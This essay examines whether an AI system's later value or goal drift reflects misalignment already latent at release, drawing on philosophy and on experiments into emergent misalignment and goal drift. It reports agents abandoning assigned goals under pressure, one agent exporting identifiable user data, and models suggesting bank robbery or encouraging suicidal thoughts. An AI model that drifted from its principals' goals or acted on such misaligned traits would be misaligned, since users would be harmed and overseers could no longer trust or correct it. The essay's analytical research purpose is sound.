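But the norm of reaction does help to state a nontrivial version of the latent-misalignment view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports Philip Kitcher's proposal to use "genetic determinism" for the claim that many norms of reaction are roughly flat or parallel, at least over some range of environments. Everyone agrees that genes and environments together produce traits, but whether the norms are flat is an empirical question. The corresponding claim about AI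 would be that a model that drifts in one deployment drifts in nearly all of them, which is false of Model A in the table.

### When ordinary inputs are enough

A defender's best reply to the charge of triviality is to concede that some sequence of inputs would corrupt almost any system, and to claim only that ordinary, foreseeable inputs are enough to corrupt a particular model.

For example, the developers of Seth Herd's agent could have foreseen that an agent which works for months will at some point have to decide who counts as a person. If nearly every copy then starts counting hens or other AIs as people, it is reasonable to blame the developers for releasing a faulty agent, as one would blame the builders of a bridge that cracked in its first winter. The claim could also be shown to be false for a particular model, if someone put a thousand copies through realistic simulated deployments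 and only a handful changed.

For this to work, the defender has to say which inputs are ordinary before seeing which ones cause drift. Otherwise any input that causes drift can be called foreseeable afterwards. Stich shows how easily the boundary between ordinary and extraordinary conditions can shift. He asks whether a person who falls ill from a chemical that occurs naturally in the local drinking water has an illness due to the chemical, or an innate disease that can be prevented by avoiding the water. He then asks what we should say if the substance is nitrogen in the air. Similarly, a web page with hidden hostile instructions is a normal hazard for an agent that browses the internet, but an extraordinary one for an agent that reads only its own company's invoices.

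The number of users matters too. A one-in-a-million kind of conversation is rare for any one user, but a service with ten million conversations a day should expect about ten of them. A developer could reasonably be expected to prepare for that kind of conversation, even though most copies of the model will never encounter it.

Choosing the widest possible range of conditions doesn't solve the problem. Stich suspects that if "normal" covered every physically possible upbringing, no belief would count as innate, because some experiences are strange enough to prevent a child from acquiring almost any concept. Similarly, probably no goal would count as latent if it had to appear under all possible inputs. Elizabeth O'Neill advises biologists always to state the environments in which a trait does or doesn't develop, advice the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. For a model, that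 would mean stating the tasks, the length of use, the kind of memory, and who can write to it.

Even with all of this stated, the defender's reply doesn't establish the latent-goal reading. Every child normally comes to believe that water quenches thirst, and Stich thinks an account that makes that belief innate is of no philosophical interest. In an example the encyclopedia takes from André Ariew, people normally acquire a typical set of gut bacteria, but the bacteria come from outside. Similarly, an assistant with memory will almost always learn its user's name within a few days, though it didn't know the name when the company released it.

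Drift could work the same way. A model might have no trace of a certain goal at release, yet learn it within a month in almost every workplace, because almost all of them contain the material that teaches it. Its developers would have released a model with a serious and foreseeable fault, but a test for the goal at release would correctly find nothing.

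## What would show that the later value was there at release?

On the latent-goal reading, the system already had the later goal at release, so some fact about the released model has to make this true. A test for the goal should look for that fact, which could concern the model's behaviour, its internal workings, or what it would conclude if it thought about its values. The same model can have the goal by one of these criteria and lack it by another.

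Behaviour is the easiest evidence to check. If a model already has a value, it should act on that value in many situations besides the one that first drew attention. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that outputs evaluators approve of are not enough to show that a model is aligned, and that its dispositions must also stay stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. It seems fair to require the same stability before concluding that a model had a hidden bad value.

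Evidence from inside the network would be more direct. Zare describes Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for treating an internal state as a representation. The most important one here is use, meaning that the state helps determine what the model does. Researchers can test for use by altering the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Reflection gives less direct evidence, but people often take it seriously in one another. If a man would agree after an hour's thought that his own principles forbid eating meat, we might say he was committed to this all along.

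Suppose engineers test Seth Herd's canteen agent on the day of its release with ten thousand varied orders, and it always buys the cheapest eggs. Inside the network they find activity that corresponds to animal suffering and rises when a supplier's page describes cages, but boosting or suppressing it doesn't change the order. They then let a copy spend an afternoon thinking about who counts as a person, and it concludes that hens do. Judging by its behaviour, the agent has no concern for hens. Its internal workings suggest that it has the concept of their suffering but doesn't use it when ordering. If we go by the copy's conclusion, the agent was committed to caring about hens from the start.

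The opposite disagreement is also possible. An agent might always buy free-range eggs because its training examples came from expensive caterers, then decide on reflection that this was a pointless habit. Behaviour and internal use matter most for the latent-goal reading because they concern what the model was already doing. A conclusion the model has not yet reached is good evidence only if the reasoning needed to reach it adds little that is new.

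### A trait can be represented without being in control

Research on emergent misalignment provides a real example of a model representing a trait before displaying it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

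To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 or so whose activity had risen most, then strengthened each one to see what it did. One of those with the strongest effects corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

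Wang and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that had already gone wrong. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant structure before any fine-tuning that would make a model go wrong. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity while reading it came from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, with an overlap 657 times what random directions would give.

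A model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf blocked those directions throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, but blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which otherwise gave no misaligned answers to these questions, raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

A defender of the latent-goal reading could cite this as evidence. Bad advice on one subject contains no instructions for being malicious about everything else, so much of the content of the later trait must have come from the model. But that content did not guide the model's answers before anyone intervened. A model that has learned from a wide range of human writing needs some way to represent reckless speakers, much as a novelist needs to understand murderers. The fine-tuning seems to have made an existing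 representation guide the model's answers, which fits the susceptibility reading better.

Wang and colleagues also found that further training on about 200 examples of good behaviour completely suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. If an unused representation of a value were enough for a model to have that value, this model would have been latently aligned while it was misaligned.

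Both experiments changed the weights by deliberate fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. Nadaf's results come from one model and don't show whether the structure arose in pretraining or post-training. Blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented the model from playing any bad character.

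### Reasoning as a wider test

Herd's main argument, from 2025, is about what a system would conclude on reflection. Herd imagines a future agent called SuperClaude, which handles long tasks, remembers some of what it learns, and reasons roughly as well as a smart, focused person. It starts out helpful, harmless and honest, and Herd stipulates that its weights contain no hidden optimizer with its own aims.

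Such an agent has to think about goals to do its job. It breaks a request into subgoals, checks whether each is worth pursuing, and works out what the user meant. It can also apply this skill to higher-level goals. After tracing a subgoal back to the user's request, the agent may ask why it is following the request. Herd thinks it has a practical reason to ask, because an agent that misunderstands its own goals is likely to pursue them badly.

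An agent's conclusions about its values may depend on cases that it makes up. Developers check a trained model on a test set, which is a collection of cases kept out of training. An agent that processes invoices normally meets only invoices, and it may behave well on all of them. But if it asks itself how its values would apply if it ran the world, it adds a case far from anything in its training to its own test set. As it reasons, it may add cases on which its values generalize badly. Any resulting change lasts if the agent stores its conclusion in memory.

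The new inputs that the latent-misalignment view requires could therefore come from the model's own reasoning, even while its users keep asking for the same things. Herd's explanation is otherwise close to that view. Herd even objects to the word "misgeneralization" because it places the fault in the network, which may have generalized correctly from a badly chosen training set.

Training on long tasks may not fully prevent this. An agent that abandons its task earns no reward, but Herd points out that this pressure weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. Training would then make the agent only about as resistant to changing its goals as the training tasks required, and some situation in deployment might require more resistance. Herd also thinks that several different goals could have produced the good behaviour of current models, and suspects that the intended goal isn't more likely than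 all the others combined, but admits that this estimate is very inexact.

A commenter on Herd's essay distinguishes reasoning about a goal from changing it as a result. People can ask why they get thirsty and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Some hunger strikers have let another goal override their thirst, but they were still thirsty. The commenter thinks following instructions may be almost as basic to a language model, because developers have used enormous amounts of computation to instill it. Models might learn a poor substitute for following instructions, or find creative ways to misread them, but the commenter finds it hard to imagine them reasoning their way out of having the goal.

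Herd draws the opposite lesson from the same example. Hunger strikers began with drives that kept them alive, thought about what mattered to them, and adopted a goal strong enough that some died for it. They couldn't stop thinking, just as a language model can't stop predicting tokens, but they could change what their thinking was for. Herd nevertheless replaced "changing" with "reinterpreting" in much of the essay, but maintained that an agent could be so wrong about its main goal that correcting the mistake would amount to changing the goal.

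The two of them largely agree about what might happen but differ over which level of the system to call its goal. The hunger strikers kept their goal if a goal is a basic drive, but acquired a new one if it is whatever governs a person's plans. We can't tell from either definition whether the new goal was latent. One striker may have cared about prison conditions for years before refusing food, while another may have learned about them from a persuasive cellmate the week before. Both reasoned their way to the same act, but only the first acted on a long-standing concern.

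Comparing copies of a model also helps here. If their conclusions depend on which argument each copy considers first, there may be no single thing the model "would conclude".

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes fairly close to such an experiment. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with itself, then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model was free to do anything. In others its task was to make itself happier, or better in any sense it chose.

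Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values of all six models and remained after the rewriting, even in a GPT-4o run that went through more than 100 versions. The models differed much more in when they stopped rewriting. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Grok-4 usually stopped when left free or when pursuing happiness, but not when trying to improve itself.

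This is mildly reassuring about the values that models express after a little reflection. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved, and the task didn't require the models to test their values against remote hypothetical cases. When Herd pressed Claude Opus 4.1 to do that in a single long conversation, the model could reproduce many of the arguments for questioning its goals, though it needed a lot of prodding. It also showed interest in preventing its values from shifting, with little prompting.

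### When the evidence fits more than one goal

A model's reflections have to start from what it learned in training, which may not determine a single answer to a question. For instance, two sets of weights fitted all of Alice's flight choices. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke describes a much more general version of this problem.

Imagine that you have never added a number above 56, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

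x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that the choice of 57 is not essential, since there must be some number above which you have never added. The sceptic is asking what fact about you could make it true that you meant plus, not how you can be sure that you did.

One reply is that your dispositions determine what you meant. You meant plus because you would have answered 125 if asked. This looks promising for a frozen language model, whose dispositions stay the same. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke thought the reply inadequate because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone might regularly answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and 12 to 6 + 7. We would normally say that this person means plus and is getting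 it wrong. If people mean whatever they are disposed to answer, this person is correctly computing some other function.

We can't settle the question by appealing to how people would answer under ideal conditions unless we can say which conditions are ideal. If they include a much larger brain, nobody knows how a person with one would answer. If they are the conditions under which people carry out their intentions, we need to know what those intentions are, which was the original question.

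Values raise the same difficulty. Suppose an assistant praises its users' bad poems. It may value honesty but lapse under social pressure, or it may value pleasing people and be good at it. A complete list of its dispositions would be the same in either case. Reflection may not help either. If the assistant thinks for a week and decides that kindness matters more than truth, this could reveal what it valued or be another mistake. Shah and colleagues require the agent to act competently, which excludes one that merely gets stuck but helps less when the supposed lapse is regular and skilful.

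Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They report that models trained to add were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier work, and many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. They would have expected a gentler decline if the models had learned the rule. They conclude that passing a test on unfamiliar inputs doesn't prove that a model has learned a rule, because the test adds only a finite number of cases to those the model has already handled.

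Prediction is still possible. In CoinRun, the simple hypothesis that the agent had learned to move right correctly predicted what happened when the coin was moved, so one can reasonably say that the agent had the wrong goal at release. But with honesty or helpfulness, several simple descriptions may fit the model's behaviour equally well. Under some of them a later failure is a mistake, and under others it reflects the model's real goal.

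Kripke's solution was that other people's corrections set the standard for what someone means by a word. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree often enough with ours. By analogy, the people who correct a deployed model would decide what its values ought to imply in a new case. Until they do, there may be no fact about whether the model's answer departs from the values they intended.

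### Translating an old goal

A goal can be definite and still not settle a question that arises later. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to things in their ontology, their model of what the world contains. An agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can no longer use the old definition to determine which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

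He proposes a way to translate the goal. Let U₀ give the value of each state in the old model. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state s′. The value of the new state is then an average:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U₀(s′)

where the sum covers all the old states. To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as accurately as possible, what the other says about the effects of actions and what the agent will see.

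De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, and the middle cell of the five with the two old middle cells, at about 50% each. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0, as one would hope.

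A slightly different goal would have been harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. In a corridor of four cells, this is also the second cell from the right, but in a corridor of five they are different cells. De Blanc's map gives the second cell from the right a value of 1 and the third from the left a value of about 0.5. But this preference has no basis in the old goal, because the agent had no reason to distinguish the two descriptions. If the agent goes to the second cell from the right, its old goal has helped to shape the new one, but it didn't already have the new one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

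The word "people" in Herd's canteen example may be like "the third cell". Training may have connected it with humans, with beings that can suffer, and with beings that can hold a conversation. Those descriptions cover much the same group in most ordinary text, but they differ on whether hens and AI agents are included.

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a related process that needn't begin with a discovery about the world. In value systematization, an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about welfare, and reinterpret or give up many of those intuitions. How far an agent goes depends on how it balances simplicity against conservatism, its tendency to preserve its existing values.

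Ngo suggests that an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might become benevolent toward agents in general, roughly as Herd's agent did. An AI that values curiosity and access to tools might instead come to seek power over the world.

A commenter asks why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would replace them with a simpler value W that covers all three, when W is at most a convenient shortcut. A person who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute doesn't stop wanting that after learning what the whole machine does. The commenter thinks that people replace their values in this way because they forget which ones were the shortcuts, and that an ideal agent wouldn't. The commenter also says that Ngo conflates ontological crises with the translation of values to a broader scale, in which the agent's picture of the world stays the same.

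Ngo answers that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with rules against lying and against causing harm may have no way to decide what to do when the two conflict, or even what counts as a lie. Systematizing resolves these questions but changes some of the values. This seems plausible for an agent that often meets such conflicts, though Ngo accepts that the whole idea is speculative.

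Ngo also suggests that new inputs might trigger systematization, so an AI might not systematize its values until after a distribution shift. He compares it to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. Ngo thinks it is better to say that such an AI starts off mostly aligned, and that systematization could make it more misaligned, than to call it latently deceptive from the start. In these cases, there is good reason to doubt that the later goal was already present at release, because the model had several values and a tendency to simplify them, and the later goal was one of several simplifications open to it.

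### Were the starting values already wrong?

Someone could accept all this and still say that a model's values at release were defective because they didn't cover what came later. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this will be true of any fixed set of values if the system is capable and autonomous enough. The failure occurs when the specification of a system's values stops responding to the process it governs. Written principles, reward functions and learned preferences can all fail in this way, though Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool under outside supervision.

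Part of the argument is that preference data also underdetermine a rater's values. When a rater prefers one reply to another, the choice may express a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, and the training data look the same in each case. Spizzirri adds that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common scale, so any fixed ranking of them will sacrifice something important.

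The part most relevant to drift is what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem. A system in wide use changes the world, and so changes what its values mean. Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift, which developers can in principle correct by retraining on newer data. Retraining would not work here because the newer data would still use the old concepts.

For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, in the sense of giving clear explanations. It later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the training didn't determine which mattered. Similarly, an assistant might learn to get its users' consent before doing anything important. Over time, the users become attached to it and agree to things they would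 once have refused, so their consent is explicit but perhaps not free.

Spizzirri's claim that these distinctions did not exist when the developers specified the values seems too strong. People have always been able to give sincere-sounding explanations that weren't their real reasons, and con artists have long gained consent by building trust, so developers could have included such cases in training. If they didn't, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and the latent-misalignment view fits quite well.

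Another of Spizzirri's examples, about who wrote a text, is harder for that view to explain. An assistant might be released when hardly anybody expects AI-drafted letters to be labelled. Millions of people then use it, readers can no longer tell who has written to them personally, and after a few years most of them regard an unlabelled letter as a kind of deception. The assistant still drafts letters exactly as it did at release, so its values haven't drifted. It was honest by the standard its developers and users shared at release, but under the new standard, which arose partly because so many people used it, it helps people deceive one another.

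## What does the claim explain about models whose weights are fixed?

The letter-writing assistant stayed the same while the world around it changed. In the simplest kind of drift, only the context of one long session changes. This case fits the latent-misalignment view best, because nothing in the session can alter the weights. A change that ends with the session is too brief to count as value drift, but it shows how a frozen model responds to the kind of text that a stored memory might later return to its context.

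### What should happen if the view is right

Suppose the software loads no memories, so that only the context changes during use. If a model drifts, another copy given the same context should change in the same way, or at least be as likely to. Starting a new session should remove the change, because the context returns to its starting state. Models with different training should drift differently in the same context, because their weights differ.

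The predictions about repeated contexts and fresh sessions test only the determination reading, so they would hold whether or not the model had a fault at release. The prediction about training could more easily turn out false. If every model failed in the same context, the context would be the natural explanation.

None of these predictions distinguishes a latent goal from a susceptibility. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to vary what the context contains and see whether the later goal changes with it.

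### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues made an agent the portfolio manager of an imaginary fund. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget, news and growth forecasts, and used tools to check emissions and to buy and sell shares. High-emission companies grew much faster than clean ones, so the agent couldn't maximize profit and minimize emissions at the same time.

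The pressure came from emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might read that a pension fund was missing the returns it owed to retirees. The messages never told the agent to change its goal. Once it began to drift, it also received articles that praised the new direction.

The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that invested 80% as assigned without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. They tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and ran each experiment 20 times.

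When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make a profit. A stricter prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. The comparison runs all used the stricter prompt, so some of the original gap may be due to vaguer wording rather than the pressure.

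The agents drifted in both directions, which is evidence against a single latent goal. If the models had a latent preference for low emissions, the agents assigned that goal should have kept to it. The agents assigned to make a profit drifted further, but Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the models' own preferences or from differences between the two sets of messages.

In a harder version, the agent's overall goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to notice that the fund had reached this amount, sell its high-emission shares and buy only clean ones. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the longest averaged about 91,000 tokens. The longer this phase was, the more the agents drifted afterwards.

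GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, and its purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs. The other agents tended to fail more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, and keeping old shares could be carelessness. But when asked at the end to state their goals, the agents gave answers that largely matched their scores. After goal switching under pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of the two goals.

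### What the agents were responding to

A long context might cause drift just by putting distance between the system prompt and the agent's latest decision. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The agents mostly drifted much less than they had after a real profit phase. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also separated length from activity, though it measured success at tasks, not adherence to a goal. Agents became less successful as the number of steps grew, and padding the context didn't significantly change the rate of decline.

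Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these strings. The researchers see this as evidence of pattern-matching, a tendency to continue patterns already in the context. They call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't call its tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

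Pattern-matching would still explain why pressure alone had so little effect under the stricter prompt. An agent that had bought clean shares for ten quarters had ten examples of doing so in its context, and repeating them kept it on its assigned goal. After a long profit phase, the same tendency would lead it to keep favouring oil companies.

In another test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued a profit phase that the other had written. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own profit phase, and Claude made purchases that went against its goal, though most of the individual differences were not significant. Given the same history, GPT-4o mini still drifted much more than Claude. This supports the prediction about different models better than the main experiment does, because each agent in the main experiment had written its own history.

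In the test closest to a fresh session, which applied no pressure, the researchers cleared the context after the profit phase but kept the system prompt and the shares. Drift no longer rose significantly with the length of that phase, as the latent-misalignment view predicts. A fresh session restores the model's original probabilities, but it doesn't undo what the agent did in the old one, so the agent still owned the oil companies.

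These results fit the susceptibility reading. The models already tended to continue patterns, but the profit goal came from the prompt and the history. Even if "carry on as before" counts as a hidden goal, like the CoinRun agent's goal of moving right, the agents that stayed loyal would have had it too. It describes how a model picks up goals from its context but doesn't predict which goal it will pick up. Still, the tendency was present at release, and a developer who knew about it could have tested for it.

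### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models scored about zero for drift under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon a profit goal. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

Each newer model then took over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted, and ran for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, though both had stayed steady under the same pressure before. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal of cutting emissions, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most of the others recognized the right goal and spent each new budget on it, but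 didn't sell the shares they had inherited.

Two experiments with Qwen3-235B give especially clear evidence of where the later goal came from. In one, the model took over from GPT-4o mini with a prompt to maximize profit, but it moved toward cutting emissions. In the other, it pursued profit for 15 quarters and continued to do so after the researchers rewrote its prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Both times it followed its history instead of its prompt, and the pressure pushed in the same direction as the history. The weights were the same throughout, so a latent preference for one of the two goals can't explain both results.

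Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed to adopt the rewritten goal in its standard mode, but usually succeeded in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before acting. An operator can turn this mode on without changing the weights, so how much a released model drifts depends partly on how people run it.

Results also varied considerably between runs that began from the same inherited history. This is consistent with the prediction about repeated contexts, because chance plays a part and the later news and emails differed. The variation makes a susceptibility easy to miss. A model that drifts in one run out of ten will show no drift in three independent test runs about 73% of the time.

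Drift also depended on the task. The researchers built a simulated emergency room in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure favoured treating the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Resistance to drift involved more than obeying the system prompt. When a user openly contradicted the prompt in the trading simulation, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than the Gemini models did, although it was often more prone to drift.

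### Does drift level off?

If each drifted reply becomes an example for the next one, drift could in principle keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. They compared smaller open models with GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that kept to the original goal. At each turn t, they measured

Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where qₜ and pₜ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

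One of their tasks was to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. For the larger Llama model, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so D* was about 14.8.

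Rearranging the equation gives an average next divergence of 15.507 − 0.049Dₜ, which is about 14.5 after a divergence of 20 and about 15.0 after a divergence of 10. The model's distance from GPT-4.1 at one turn barely affected its distance at the next, so little divergence accumulated.

The other task used models to play customers in shopping and airline conversations. There, reminding a model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and improved the ratings from another model acting as judge. But reminders didn't help on every measure. In the rewriting task, they slightly raised the estimated equilibrium for the larger Llama model.

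The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, too few to show what happens over several hundred. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 without being misaligned. Dongre and colleagues distinguish between context drift, in which a model loses relevant information, and departure from intended values.

Longer tests give mixed results. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after a history in which 90% of the verdicts were the same. The history biased the next verdict about as much after 5 turns as after 50. In the trading simulation, by contrast, drift grew as the profit phase lengthened to 64 quarters. More of the same context may affect an agent that has to reverse its whole strategy more than it affects a single verdict.

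An assigned value can also fade without another replacing it. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models at the start of a 100-turn conversation to express either strong benevolence or its opposite. Under either instruction, the models gradually moved toward neutral. This could be a return to their trained default, though that default may also change during a conversation. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models given no such instruction expressed their own bias strongly in the first turn and more mildly in later turns, as the user pushed the other way.

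Some failures in long sessions are better described as losing track of an instruction. In all seven models that *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested, long histories made it harder to apply a safety constraint from earlier in the interaction. Giving the agent the correct rule directly helped much more than methods that had to find it in the history. OpenAI found a similar weakness in one of its models and changed the training, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That response fits the latent-misalignment view, since OpenAI treated the problem as a fault from training.

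But the fault may lie outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how software that compresses a long context can delete a safety constraint because the task has not needed it so far. A model that would have obeyed the constraint then acts without it. On the latent-misalignment view, this can count as a flaw in the system that the developer released, but it does not show that the model had a goal opposed to safety.

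### Assigned goals and trained values

Most of these experiments put the agent's goal in a prompt, a limitation that Arike and colleagues acknowledge. An employee who gradually stops following a memo hasn't necessarily changed her values, and may even be acting on them. Arike and colleagues found that emails were most effective at causing drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by describing how higher returns would help pensioners. Developers try to instil those values in training, so an agent can drift from its assigned goal because it is still acting on its trained values.

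*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested this sort of conflict more directly. Each run had 12 programming tasks, with code comments that argued against the agent's instructions. GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to put speed ahead of security checks, but by the ninth task it was breaking that instruction in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted from the same instruction, but both models abandoned an instruction to export users' data without anonymizing it.

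The latent-goal reading fits these two models fairly well, but they moved toward security and privacy, so the fit is weak evidence of latent misalignment. Grok Code Fast 1 is more worrying. It was told to protect privacy, but it sometimes exported identifiable data after reading comments about the value of complete records. The paper suggests it may have had weaker safety training, which would match the prediction that training affects drift, but the experiments didn't test this.

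*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models without assigning them a lasting goal. The researchers asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers and 13.5% of GPT-5's, generally toward the politics of the text.

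That direction again suggests susceptibility, though the models also contributed to the shift. Masking the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce it, so the models seem to have extended a text's general outlook to questions the text no longer discussed. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument isn't always a fault. Geng and colleagues also measured the changes immediately afterwards, so their results don't show how long the changes would last.

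In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the helpful character that post-training gives a model by default, which is closer to a trained value. They had three open models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated the default assistant from the other characters. They then tracked the models' positions along this direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt.

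The models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed their emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Nobody had given it another goal in a prompt, so forgetting an assignment can't explain the change.

Lu and colleagues conclude that even here, the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. The content of that message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect), but it poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Changing the subject to a spreadsheet might therefore quickly return the model to its usual assistant behavior, though in real conversations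 the next message usually depends on what came before.

Lu and colleagues think post-training ties models only loosely to their default character. If so, the weakness was already there at release, which fits the latent-misalignment view. However, moving away from the default didn't bring out a single hidden character. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model that had just played the demon gave harmful answers more often.

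## What happens when a system's own activity changes its memory or weights?

In principle, an enormous table could describe a frozen model's dispositions by listing every possible input and the probability of each reply. The table would not show how often each input comes up. For a model that starts afresh each session, that depends mostly on its users. But if a system keeps notes or trains on records of its own work, its behavior helps determine its later inputs. A rare mistake can then lead to inputs that make more mistakes likely, and two systems with the same table can behave very differently over a year.

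### How small errors compound

The mathematics of this problem is best known from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Most learning theory assumes that a program will receive the same kinds of input in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation learning breaks this assumption because the program's actions influence its later inputs.

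Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. On stretches of road like those in the recordings, it makes a mistake at each step with a small probability ε. One mistake takes the car to the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The program has no examples of how to get back, so it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the journey.

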